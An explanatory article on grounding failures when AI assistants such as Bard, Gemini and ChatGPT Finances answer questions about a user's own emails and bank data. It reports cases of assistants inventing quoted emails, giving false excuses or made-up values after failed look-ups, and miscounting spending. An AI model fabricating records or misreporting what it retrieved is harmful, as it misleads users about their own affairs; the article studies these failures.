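# When AI assistants misreport a user's own emails, accounts and documents

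## How an assistant reads a user's records and where errors enter

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. That training does not include a particular user's inbox or bank account, so the assistants let users connect their email, calendars, work files, chat messages and, in some products, bank accounts. Users can then ask in ordinary language what their landlord wrote or how much they spent on groceries last month.

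A user's records are the emails, transactions, files, calendar entries and messages that belong to the person or organisation asking. Grounding means basing an answer on records supplied to the model rather than on what it learned in training. A grounding failure is an answer that misstates what the user's records contain, whatever stage caused the error. In its transparency note for Copilot, Microsoft uses "grounding" more narrowly, to mean providing the model with input sources related to the user's request. Grounding in that sense can succeed even when the reply misreports the user's records.

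Suppose a user's records hold four items about a plumber: an emailed quote for $480 on 3 March, an invoice for $520 on 10 March, a credit note (a document that reduces what the customer owes) for $60 on 14 March, and a card payment of $460 on 20 March. The user asks, "What did I pay the plumber?" The answer is $460, which matches both the card payment and the invoice less the credit note. An assistant can still answer $480, $520 or $500, each because of a different error.

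### From record to answer

A connector, the software through which an assistant reads an outside account, either queries the account when the user asks or copies its contents beforehand into a searchable index. Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, which covers its workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, calls these methods federation and ingestion. Ingestion can give better search results, but the copy goes out of date between syncs. By default, an incremental sync picks up new and changed items every three hours, but deleted items remain until a full sync replaces the whole store. OpenAI offers both methods. An ordinary connection to Gmail, Calendar or Drive does not automatically create a synced index, but a workspace administrator can set one up separately for Drive.

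Several years of mail will not usually fit into the model's context, the text it has before it when it writes, so a search step called retrieval selects which records the model sees. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to resemble those in industry. The system first cuts documents into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way and finds the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's. A second model reorders these chunks, and the top few go into the context. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google calls its own way of fitting a user's data into the available space "context packing".

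The model then writes a reply, and the interface shows it, with or without links to the records behind it. Some products take further steps before showing the reply. Copilot, for example, makes more calls to the organisation's data and runs security and compliance checks on the draft. Christmann (2025), in *The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information*, considers being able to trace an answer back to its sources vital for users' understanding and trust. A user who sees "$520" beside a link to an invoice may remember that an invoice is not a payment.

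### Searching, querying and reading everything

Text search of this kind suits questions whose answer sits in one or two passages. According to Curiosity's undated help page *Why doesn’t the AI Assistant answer my questions*, the company's assistant can summarise a flight confirmation, but it cannot answer "When was my last email from Jane?" or count the emails that mention the budget. The search ranks emails by their similarity to the question, and every email from Jane is somewhat similar, but nothing in the score favours the latest date. *CALMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for chat assistants, lists the same limitation and adds that search by meaning misses exact strings such as ticket numbers and specific names. An ordinary mail program can answer the question about Jane by filtering by sender and sorting by date.

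"Last" makes the question an aggregation, which means the answer must be computed over many records, like a total, a count, or the latest or largest item. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks for the youngest candidate. The system must look at every CV, because the one it skips may be the right one, but ordinary retrieval passes on a fixed number of chunks whatever the question. If each chunk records one payment, the limit is ten chunks, and the user has paid the plumber twelve times, the total will be wrong even if the assistant adds correctly.

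Even when no total is needed, search over real messages misses a good deal. Hattori (2026), in *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, used 100 test questions to search one person's 358,896 messages from LINE, a messaging app. The top five results from the best combination of keyword and meaning-based search included, on average, 69.7% of the passages that directly supported an answer. That figure is probably too high, because Hattori chose the combination using the same 100 questions. Results were worse for the 17 questions that drew on many conversations.

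A structured query is a database call that filters and sums, usually written in SQL. It covers every row and its arithmetic is exact, so it suits data already in a table, such as card transactions. Emails aren't in a table, so Koshorek and colleagues have a model draft a set of columns from a dozen sample documents, fill in one row per document, and translate each question into SQL. The method assumes that every document describes the same kind of thing, as a folder of CVs does. The plumber's four papers break that assumption, but each has an amount, so a query that sums the amounts will return $1,520 with no arithmetical error.

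*Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data* (Christmann and Weikum, 2025) compared the approaches on the invented mail, calendars, purchases, workouts and listening histories of 20 fictional people, with about 40,000 events each. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, text search gave the exact answer to 14.9% of questions and generated SQL to 31.9%. The paper's own hybrid, which runs database-style operations but can also extract values from free text, reached 38.6%. Because the model is old and the questions are hard, the ranking of the three methods is more informative than their scores. In half of 50 wrong answers from the hybrid, the error was in the query it built from the question. In the rest, it found the wrong events or extracted the wrong values.

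They also point to double-counting, since a calendar entry and a social media post may record the same football match. Their remedy is to merge events whose times overlap. This would not help with the plumber, because the invoice was paid ten days after it was issued. An assistant that added the invoice and the payment together would report $980.

The remaining option is to skip retrieval and load everything into a long context. This works well for one contract or one email thread, but less well when the answer depends on every line. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could count and compare items scattered through long texts. Most scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models labelled single items well enough but did poorly at identifying the relevant ones and combining them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge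 Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested 33 models on generated business documents. These models were also much worse at combining information across documents than at extracting it from one, and their performance declined markedly beyond 32,000 tokens. Newer models have since appeared, and Bertsch and colleagues note a workaround in which a program has the model label each item separately and does the counting itself.

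### Errors before the model writes

Some records never reach the assistant, and a better model would not fix this. According to OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app with admin-managed sync in ChatGPT*, results may be missing while ChatGPT is still copying an organisation's Teams messages, and the copy does not index attachments separately. The assistant would therefore miss a credit note posted as a PDF unless its text also appeared in a message. Search also leaves out SharePoint files larger than 100 MiB, according to OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT*.

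Other records are in the index, but the search misses them. Leung and colleagues describe a passage on typhoons that referred to "the country" without naming the Philippines, so a question about the Philippines did not retrieve it. A search for a plumber's payment can fail in the same way, because the card statement's line for 20 March may show a company name and no word resembling "plumber". The assistant can also lose a record after the search has found it. In another case from Leung and colleagues, the question was which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found the passage giving one of them eight years, but the reordering step ranked it too low to pass on, and the model answered that the other defendant's four years was longer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls it a packing failure when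 the needed evidence is missing from the final context, and separates this from retrieval and generation failures because each needs a different fix.

The assistant says $520 because the model was shown the invoice but not the credit note or the card payment. The answer scores differently on faithfulness and correctness. Faithfulness is how far the records shown to the model support the answer's claims, and common scoring methods express it as the share of claims that pass. Correctness is agreement with the full set of records, including those the model was not shown. "The plumber's bill was $520" is faithful to the invoice but wrong as an answer to the question. "You paid $520" also assumes that the user paid the invoice in full. A strict checker should reject that assumption, but one that only looks for the figure in the source will pass it.

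The two measures can diverge in less harmful ways. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering inside companies, counts a reply as faithful but incorrect if it states that evidence is missing when the question did have an answer. An example would be "I can see an invoice but no payment." This is an abstention, a statement that the records do not answer the question or could not be read. It would serve the user far better than an answer of $520.

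The $480 figure comes from a quote that a later record has superseded. The quote is still in the mailbox, concerns the right job, and may match the wording of the question better than a terse card entry does. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how often outdated values from an assistant's store of personal facts, such as the old time of a regular meeting that has since moved, end up in its prompts. When the store did not link new values to the old ones they replaced, 70.3% of prompts contained an outdated value, usually beside the current one. When it linked them correctly, none of 1,200 prompts did. The test deliberately revised 80% of its facts, so an ordinary user would encounter outdated values less often than the 70.3% suggests.

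Linking records correctly is the difficult part. The system keeps an outdated value if it misses a link and removes a current one if it makes a false link. I think financial records make this harder for any system of this design, because a credit note changes an invoice without replacing it. A rule that kept only the newest document from the plumber would leave only the $60 figure.

Deng and Sinchaisri also counted the prompts that included facts about the wrong person. With the links in place, there were still 145, all among the 223 questions where two people shared a first name. A user who has hired two plumbers called Dave could run into the same error, and filtering out old records would not prevent it.

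### Errors in the writing

A model can misread records even when the right ones are in its context. Leung and colleagues show one answer that blended the facts of two defendants, and another that reported a $30 million reduction in a company's liabilities as $50 million because the model had wrongly added two figures. In the plumber's case, a model would arrive at $400 if it subtracted the $60 credit from the card payment, which already reflects the credit.

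The answer $500 is a fabrication, meaning a record, amount or event that appears nowhere in the data. No record contains that sum, and no sensible calculation on the records produces it. It falls midway between the quote and the invoice, so it looks plausible to someone who half remembers either. Roig found that models that excel at locating existing facts may still fabricate others.

Fabrication is especially hard to spot when the assistant tried to look something up and the look-up failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to request values such as an account balance from a simulated internal system, and made every response unusable. In 14.1% of cases the model either presented a value the response could not support or declined with a false excuse, for instance that it had no access to balances. The rate depended largely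 on how the system reported the failure. It was zero when the response carried an explicit error and 45.3% when it carried the status "ok" and a blacked-out value. Adding one sentence that required the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

The same confusion can occur in live products. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* warns that finding a filename does not confirm that ChatGPT retrieved the file's contents. An assistant may therefore say "I checked your invoice" when it has seen only the filename. It can also treat missing information as a negative answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018 and replied that it had raised nothing, when the documents did not cover the point. Likewise, an assistant that finds no record of a payment could tell the plumber's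 customer that they never paid.

### Why nobody else can catch the mistake

If an assistant gets the height of a mountain wrong, anyone can check it in an atlas, and the model may have learned the right figure in training. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on such prior knowledge. It takes questions a model answers correctly unaided, supplies a misleading passage, and measures how often the model abandons its correct answer. That test can't be used for what the user paid the plumber, because the model had no correct answer to begin with. The mistake can be found only by checking the user's own data.

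Researchers also have trouble getting access to users' records. When Christmann and Weikum tested their system on real data, 20 students ran it on their own laptops with the internet connection disabled, and the researchers never saw the records. The students had to grade the answers themselves, and they judged about 28% of the answers to their own questions fully correct. They could grade them partly because the system showed which events it had used. People who ask an assistant what they paid in March have often forgotten the amount, and without seeing those events they would have to check their card statement.

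## Google's assistants in Gmail, 2023 to 2026

Google stores its users' mail, so its assistant can search an inbox without sending anything to another company. Journalists have tried successive versions of the assistant on their own accounts since 2023, sometimes asking similar questions. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of which errors have become rarer and which have persisted through several model changes.

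### Bard Extensions

On 19 September 2023 Google connected Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to Gmail, Docs, Drive and several other services. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) introduced the feature as Bard Extensions. One suggested use was having Bard search a user's Gmail for the dates that suited everyone for a trip to the Grand Canyon.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times tried Bard on his own Gmail that week and described the results in a column that Jordan News republished. He asked Bard to analyse all of his email and name his biggest psychological issues. Bard answered that he worried about the future, and cited an email in which he had supposedly said he was afraid of failing. When Roose asked to see it, Bard produced a message with the subject line "book review: Elon Musk", which expressed a fear that Musk would fail at something big.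 Roose had never sent such an email. The link under the answer led to a newsletter he had received, which contained a review of a book about Musk but not the quoted words. The search had found a real, loosely related email, and the model had made up the quotation and attributed it to Roose.

Roose told Bard to try again using only emails he had sent. Bard quoted a message to a friend in which Roose doubted that he was cut out to be a successful investor, but Bard had invented that email too, according to Best of AI, a news-summary site. Bard also repeatedly got airline details wrong and offered Roose a train that did not exist.

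Jack Krawczyk, the director of Bard, told Roose that Extensions was mostly limited to retrieving and summarising information, and that it might still fail on harder prompts. "Trial and error is still definitely required at this point," he said. This is a fair response about the psychological assessment, which few people would expect a search tool to handle, but it does not explain the Musk email, because quoting a message is retrieval.

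Casey Newton described different errors in Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*. He asked Bard for his oldest email with a friend he had been writing to in Gmail for 20 years, and it showed him one from 2021. He also asked which messages might need a prompt reply, and it suggested an advertisement for printer ink.

The likely cause of the first mistake is that Bard read very few emails. pnote.eu's *My circus, my monkeys*, a newsletter post from the same week, found that every answer drew on at most five messages. Its writer guessed that the model turned the question into a Gmail search and answered from the top five results. WIRED's *How to Use Google Bard to Find Your Stuff* (2023) also noted that Bard often referred to five messages. If the guess is right, Newton received the oldest of a handful of emails returned by a search that did not sort by date.

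In Pocketables' *Bard gets major upgrade as a personal assistant* (2023), a blogger asked Bard how many emails his wife had sent him. Bard seems to have first searched for the word "wife", since its results included a stranger's comment about a wife's phone plan. When he gave her name, Bard said she had sent five emails and listed them. He checked Gmail and found seven from the past month alone. The newest of Bard's five was about six months old, so recent mail had not been given priority. Bard had apparently counted the emails it was given and reported that number as the total.

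All of these are single-user trials, and the testers were often trying to find the product's limits. They show that Bard could make these errors, but not how often it did.

### Why the double-check button could not help

Google improved a checking tool for Bard on the day it launched Extensions. When a user pressed the "G" button, Bard looked for web pages that supported or contradicted each statement in its answer. Newton tried it on an answer about Radiohead, a band that has never won a Brit Award. The tool highlighted a sentence that credited the band with nine, because Google Search had found contrary information.

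No web page records whether Roose told anyone he was afraid of failing, so a web search on that claim would probably find nothing, just as it would for a true claim about his inbox. The search could also mislead, because reviews of books about Musk are easy to find online and the tool might have counted a passage resembling the invented quotation as support. To check the claim, the tool would have had to search Roose's mail again and compare the quotation with the text of the message.

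Google did not offer the double-check button for answers generated with Extensions. Newton said that Extensions got a lot wrong and had "no button to press" to improve the results. In October 2024, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* still listed responses generated with extensions as an exception.

The list of source emails under each answer was more useful. Roose discovered the invented quotation by opening the linked newsletter. In pnote.eu's *Fact or fiction*, the writer asked Bard for embarrassing content in his inbox and got descriptions of an angry draft to a former partner and a friend's email about sexual health. Bard listed its sources as a newsletter about writing, a boarding pass, two train notifications and a hotel booking. A source list is much less help when the assistant omits something. Newton's email from 2021 was a real message between the right two people,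 and he knew it was the wrong answer only because he remembered the earlier emails.

### Gemini in Gmail in 2025

In or around May 2025, John Brandon tested the next generation, Gemini, on an inbox of about 650,000 emails for the Tom's Guide article *I'm using Gemini now for my Gmail*. Gemini summarized individual emails and threads accurately every time, but it did badly on questions about the whole inbox. When he asked whom he had emailed most that year and that month, it named two people he had barely dealt with. When he asked which emails had a shipping label attached, it found four, although several dozen had arrived in the previous two months.

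Gemini also declined to show the emails with the largest attachments, but it did not give a false answer. Brandon pointed out that Gmail's search box can filter messages by size and date. Gemini either did not run such a query or did not run it properly. He asked Google about his results and received no reply.

### How Personal Intelligence chooses what to read

In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, an optional setting that lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history together. Google released it as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Earlier versions often needed an explicit instruction to look in Gmail, but with the setting on, Gemini determines whether a question calls for the user's records.

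*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a white paper that Google published with the launch, outlines the process. Suppose a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model first determines what information it needs, then searches for it using tool calls, which are requests to other programs. It might search recent emails for the hotel booking and run another search for past restaurant reservations. These searches build on Google's work in dense retrieval, its name for search by meaning.

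The results then have to fit into the model's context. Gemini 3's context held up to one million tokens at the time, but Venkatachary notes that a user's emails and photos often exceed this "by orders of magnitude". If Brandon's 650,000 emails averaged only 200 tokens each, they would total 130 million tokens, and less than 1% of them would fit at once. Google addresses this with context packing, which Venkatachary describes as identifying and synthesising suitable information and placing it in the model's working memory.

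The word "synthesising" suggests that the model sometimes reads a condensed version of a record instead of the original. The white paper's privacy section supports this interpretation, since it mentions "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help to answer prompts. Condensed records let the model cover more of the inbox, but it can't draw on the details they leave out. The summary "booked a hotel in Taipei, May", for example, would omit the checkout date.

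This design is much more capable than a single search that returns five emails, because the model can search several times, in several places, and hold far more text. But it still answers from a selection of the user's records, and Venkatachary does not explain how the system decides that it has found enough. Earlier in the process, the system separates general questions from personal ones to save time. If it mistakes a personal question for a general one, its answer could use none of the user's records.

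### Google's list of known failures

Venkatachary's white paper lists eight known problems, with at least one example of each, but does not report how often they occur. It also does not identify which parts of the system cause them, though readers can usually make a reasonable guess from the examples. Three of the problems most directly concern what a user's records contain.

Incomplete information is the broadest category. Google's example is a user who asks for a summary of last month's activities when the system has information for only a fraction of them. The gaps can arise at any stage before the model writes the summary. Some activities leave no trace in a Google account, the user may not have connected the app that holds others, and the search or the packing step may drop the rest. In each case, the user sees a fluent summary of only part of the month. Each sentence may be faithful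 to the records the model received, but the user cannot tell whether little happened that month or the search missed things. If the assistant reported which apps and dates it had covered, the user could at least judge what might be missing.

The second problem is mixed-up timelines. In Google's example, the model treats a graduate programme's application deadline as past when it is still to come. The search has found the right email, so the error most likely arises when the model writes its answer and has to compare a date in the email with today's date.

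The New York Times's personal technology columnist describes a case of this in *A tech writer puts Google's AI to the test*, which the Miami Herald reprinted in May 2026. Gemini had planned his family trip well from his emailed bookings. But when he asked for restaurants near his hotel after arriving in Hong Kong, it listed restaurants near his previous hotel, in Taiwan. Google told him this was a known issue. The method that Deng and Sinchaisri tested, which links an outdated fact to the one that replaced it, would not have prevented the mistake, because the Hong Kong booking did not replace the Taiwan one. Both were valid for their own dates, and choosing between them required the current date.

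Gmail's AI can get times wrong even when the details are all in one email. *Your Inbox Shouldn't Hallucinate Flight Changes*, an undated emailexpert post by Andrew Bonar, describes a card that the AI displayed above a flight confirmation. The card showed a departure time of 1:15 PM in red, with 3:20 PM struck through, as if the airline had moved the flight. The struck-through time belonged to the return flight in the same booking. The flight had not changed, but Bonar had begun checking whether the airline owed him compensation. Every time on the card came from the email he had open, so search could not have caused the error. The strikethrough made the error worse because travellers recognise it as the sign of a schedule change. The card also gave the flight time as 25 minutes, a clue that a hurried reader could easily miss.

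The third problem is that the model "often", according to Venkatachary, takes a confirmation email as proof that a purchase or booking still stands. It may miss that the user later returned the item or cancelled the reservation. In Google's example, it recommends the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.

An unwanted book recommendation does little harm, but the same assumption can produce a wrong figure. Someone who orders two $180 coats to compare sizes and returns one has spent $180. The two order confirmations add up to $360, and an assistant that gave that total could cite a genuine email for each coat. This is a retrieval error if the return notice never reached the model, and a writing error if it did. The search could easily miss a notice headed "We've processed your request".

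Before treating a purchase as final, an assistant could search for later messages with the same order number. The search must match the number exactly rather than look for similar meaning. It could still miss a coat returned in a shop, because such a return may leave no email. The safest answer would say only that the user placed an order, since that is what the confirmation shows.

The other five problems have more to do with how the model interprets a person than with what a record states.

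| Known problem | Google's example | Where it probably begins |
|---|---|---|
| Over-personalisation | A coffee lover asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary of coffee shops | Writing: the model gives a true fact too much weight |
| Mistaking another person's preferences for the user's | A receipt for heavy metal tickets, a present for a brother, leads to suggestions of similar concerts | Writing: the receipt names the buyer but not the reason |
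| Misinterpreting relationships | The model takes a mother for a grandmother, or a sibling for a friend | Writing, from ambiguous emails |
| Missing major life changes | The model suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Before the search if no record of the separation exists, otherwise retrieval or writing |
| Overlooking corrections | A user mentions not usually eating steak and gets a steakhouse suggestion a week later | Retrieval if the correction never reaches the model, otherwise writing |

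In most of these examples, the assistant gives bad advice without misstating a record. They become grounding failures when the assistant states an assumption as fact, for instance by telling the user "you went to a heavy metal concert in May" based on the brother's tickets.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) calls this kind of statement over-inference, meaning a claim about a user that goes beyond the evidence. The August study gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One was a software engineer at a Seattle startup who had gone rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home.

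An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, picked out every claim about the user and sorted the claims into four groups: those that restated the facts, extended them by one common-sense step, relied on a stereotype, or had no basis. The last two groups counted as over-inference. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases.

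Across 143,616 claims, the models' over-inference rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7%, with Gemini 3 Flash at 41.1%. The rate varied more by task than by model. It was 27.0% when the models chose a present and 57.8% when they described a home they knew nothing about.

These percentages are not error rates for questions about an inbox. The models were given three typed facts and no emails, and several tasks almost required them to invent details. The recommendation letter, for example, had to be convincing. Any claim that the three facts did not support counted against the model, even if it happened to be true of the invented person. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer, the judge marked just 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims as incorrect. Asking for the date of a booking is much closer to that task than to "describe my apartment".

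The study could also miss some of the errors on Google's list. Inferring that a user likes heavy metal from a receipt for heavy metal tickets takes one common-sense step, so the judge might well have accepted it as reasonable. The inference was wrong because the tickets were a present, which only the user knew.

A small pilot in the same study is relevant to Google's problem with life changes. Over eight rounds of conversation, the models kept a written profile of each of two invented users. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro's profiles contained about 50 inferred attributes on average and GPT-5.5's contained 125. Sun and colleagues saw no model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one user's profile after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions favoured keeping old entries, but they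 allowed a model to remove one that a new message directly contradicted. An assistant that stores such guesses may later treat one as something the user said.

### Tests and product changes in 2026

Reviewers found Personal Intelligence clearly better than its predecessors at finding personal details. In *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, a review for The Verge, Johnson (2026) wrote that a year earlier Gemini had needed a lot of help to reach her information and regularly got it wrong, but that it now did "the personal stuff reliably". It worked out from her data that she used to live in the Ballard area of Seattle, and left Ballard out of a list of neighbourhoods unfamiliar to her. Most of the mistakes she reported were about the outside world, such as a café that did not exist.

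Simple look-ups could still fail. In April 2026 the angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous asked Gemini about his coming flight to Tokyo. It answered that he was flying Japan Airlines to Narita, but he had booked United to Haneda. He does not say which email, if any, the answer came from, so Gemini may have searched poorly or invented the details. Roose had complained about wrong airline details two and a half years earlier.

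The same investor gave Gemini its top mark for listing the company founders he had emailed most a year earlier. Brandon's Gemini got a similar question wrong in 2025, so this may reflect a real improvement. But the investor also wrote that he had forgotten most of the people on the list, and he did not check it against a count of his emails. Although he could recognise the names as genuine, he could not tell from memory whether anyone was missing or the order was wrong.

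AI Inbox, a Gmail view that picks out tasks and topics from incoming mail, also left out some emails. Android Authority's *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (2026) praises AI Inbox for finding a parking warning in an email with a vague subject line. Each task had a button that opened the original message. But when the reviewer and his partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes showed it to only one of them. It also ignores anything Gmail has filed under Promotions or Social, so a bill filed there will not appear.

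Each of these trials is one person's experience, and none of the reviewers had a full list of right answers to score against. Measured rates of finding the right email come from research tests such as EnronQA. The trials suggest that Gemini invents whole emails less readily than Bard did and finds single facts more often, but still misses records and confuses dates. Consistent with this, Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* explains that Gmail first finds the most relevant emails and then generates an answer from them, which is much the same as what the pnote.eu writer guessed about Bard in 2023. The page adds that this "eliminates the need to review individual messages", but Brandon and the Pocketables blogger discovered that their answers were incomplete by reviewing the messages.

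Users now have better ways to check Gemini's answers. Woodward promised that Gemini would try to reference or explain the information it took from connected apps, and that users could ask when it did not. By October 2026, Google's help page on the double-check button had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which describes a Sources button that can link to the user's own emails and documents. Some answers have no such button. Google describes the linked content as "related to" parts of the answer, which is a weaker claim than saying the content supports the answer.

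Meanwhile, these features have reached many more people. In March, Google began extending Personal Intelligence to free users in the United States (Google, 2026, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*). Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions about an inbox, became generally available in September (Li, 2026, *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live*). It points back to the original email (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google starts testing Gmail Live, its new voice search tool*), which helps someone looking at a screen. In October, Google brought Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, its in-car system. *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel* (Priyadarshini, 2026) lists flight updates and directions to appointments among the uses. A driver who hears the wrong terminal or address can't safely open the email to check.

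Other users did not have to opt in. *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) reported that on 10 November Google began switching on summaries of long email threads for all adult users of Workspace, its paid service for organisations. Individuals can turn them off. Gemini did best at summarising single threads in Brandon's trial, so this is a safer default than automatic answers about a whole inbox would be. A week later, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks in Gemini, which carries out jobs on a user's behalf, was now free in six countries and would work more closely with Workspace. If Gemini misreads a booking during such a job, the user may discover the error only after Gemini has acted on it.

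## ChatGPT with connected bank accounts

Bank transactions should be easier for an assistant to report than email because each has a date, an amount and an account, so a program can filter and total them exactly. But money can leave an account without being spent, so even answering "How much did I spend last month?" requires working out which outgoing transactions were spending.

OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT on 15 May 2026. More than 200 million people a month were already asking the chatbot about budgeting, investments and financial plans, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Plus subscribers gained access in June. The feature, called Finances, has since opened to US users on the free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*.

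### What ChatGPT receives

Most of the data comes through Plaid, a company that links apps to more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts such as loans and credit card balances. It cannot see full account numbers or move money. A separate connection to Experian, a credit bureau, supplies the user's credit report and score. Users can connect Plaid, Experian or both.

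Even when an account connects successfully, the bank may share balances but withhold the full transaction history, investment holdings, loan details, interest rates or due dates. If a lender sends a loan's balance without its interest rate, ChatGPT can report the debt correctly but lacks the data to work out what the loan costs.

The transactions also need interpreting. CFOtech US notes that raw bank data often has unclear or inconsistent descriptions, so Plaid uses its own model to identify merchants and the context of payments. Plaid says this model improved income classification by 48%, but without the starting error rate, readers can't tell how many payments are still mislabeled. ChatGPT then sorts the transactions into spending categories. If it puts a pharmacy purchase under groceries, the grocery total will be wrong even though the amount, date and merchant are correct.

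Users can fill some gaps themselves by telling ChatGPT, for example, that they owe their parents money or split the rent with a partner. ChatGPT can save this as a "financial memory" for later conversations. The memory can go out of date, as when a loan from the user's parents stays on file after the last repayment, which may happen unless the user mentions the repayment or deletes the entry.

Tax Checkup, a tool within Finances, estimates the user's 2026 income tax. It extracts information from documents the user uploads during the checkup and is meant to remove Social Security numbers. The model receives only the extracted information. This protects privacy, but if the extraction step misreads the tax withheld on a pay stub, the model cannot compare the figure with the original. OpenAI tells users to check the amounts against their records.

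### What the dashboard calculates

The Finances page has a dashboard of widgets showing monthly spending by category, this month's spending against recent trends, upcoming payments, subscriptions, household bills, net worth, the make-up of an investment portfolio, daily changes in share holdings, and the credit score. A widget appears only when ChatGPT has enough connected data to produce it.

Most of these figures combine data, so one missing account can change the result. Suppose someone owns a $300,000 house with a $200,000 mortgage. If only the mortgage is connected, it lowers their calculated net worth by $200,000, when the house and mortgage together should raise it by $100,000. The user can tell ChatGPT about the house, but OpenAI says the widgets use connected data, so the dashboard might still omit the house while an answer in chat includes it.

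OpenAI does not say whether ordinary software or the language model adds up the totals. Ordinary software would make the arithmetic reliable, but something must still choose which transactions to add.

### When the data is out of date

The first sync usually takes a few minutes but occasionally takes several hours. Later syncs happen automatically, but a bank can be temporarily unavailable or require the customer to log in again. Finances may then keep showing data from the last successful sync. If a customer pays $1,500 in rent after that sync and asks how much is left until payday, ChatGPT could give an answer that matches its data but still includes the rent money.

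The Finances page shows the time of the last sync, but users who ask about their money in an ordinary chat may not see it. Including that time in the answer ("as of Tuesday evening, your balance was...") would solve most of this problem.

Missing history is harder to spot. If a bank supplies only four months of transactions and the user asks in October how much they have spent on restaurants this year, the sum of all restaurant payments on file will cover only those four months. Unless ChatGPT states the dates covered, the user will probably assume the total is for the whole year so far. Comparisons with "recent trends" have the same problem when the trend is based on a few weeks of data.

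Credit data updates even more slowly. The report and score update monthly, and the report shows the balance the lender last sent to Experian. Suppose a user pays off a $600 balance on a card with a $2,000 limit. The linked bank account may show the payment within days, while the credit report still shows the card at 30% of its limit. Each record is accurate as of its date. ChatGPT should use the newer record if the user asks what they owe, and the older one if they ask what is currently affecting their score.

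### How real transactions add up to a wrong total

OpenAI says on its help page that transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions can distort a spending breakdown if ChatGPT counts them as spending. This invented month includes all four, for a user who has connected a checking account and a credit card.

| Transaction | Adding every outflow | True spending |
|---|---:|---:|
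| Rent | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Groceries, on the card | $420 | $420 |
| Restaurants, on the card | $180 | $180 |
| Payment of the card bill | $600 | $0 |
| Transfer to savings | $400 | $0 |
| Friend's repayment for a restaurant bill | $0 | −$90 |
| Pending duplicate of a card purchase | $35 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$3,135** | **$2,010** |

The first total is 56% too high. Every line in it appears in the user's accounts, so a checker that compared each amount with the bank's data would not detect the error.

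The largest error comes from counting $600 of card spending twice, once when the user bought things at shops and restaurants and again when they paid the card bill. Ignoring card payments would fix this month's total, but only because the card's own transactions are available. If the user had connected only the checking account, the $600 payment would be the only sign of the groceries and restaurant meals, and leaving it out would reduce the total to $1,410. Matching payments to purchases is also harder in practice, because a card payment often covers the previous month's purchases.

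The $400 transferred is still the user's money. If the savings account is connected, ChatGPT can match the withdrawal from one account with the deposit in the other. If it isn't, ChatGPT can rely only on the bank's description. Excluding everything labelled "transfer" is risky too, since many people pay rent by bank transfer. In this example, doing so would remove $1,500 of real spending.

The friend's $90 has the opposite problem, because it arrives as income. A total based only on outgoing payments ignores it and shows $180 for restaurants, although the user's share was $90. To get this right, ChatGPT must match a payment from a person to an earlier payment to a restaurant, which may have been in a different month and for a different amount. The user could tell ChatGPT what the $90 was for, but would have to know that the total was wrong.

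OpenAI suggests that users ask "Do I have any duplicate payments?", but a pending charge could cause a false alarm. Card purchases commonly appear as pending before the final charge replaces them, so both versions of a $35 purchase may be in the data for a while. The amounts may differ, since a restaurant's final charge can include a tip that the pending one did not. Two identical charges can also be two real purchases, such as the same lunch bought twice, or a merchant's mistake.

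If ChatGPT correctly excludes the card payment and the savings transfer but misses the other two problems, it will report $2,135, which is only 6% too high. A user who would question $3,135 might well accept this figure and build a budget on it.

### What OpenAI's benchmark measures

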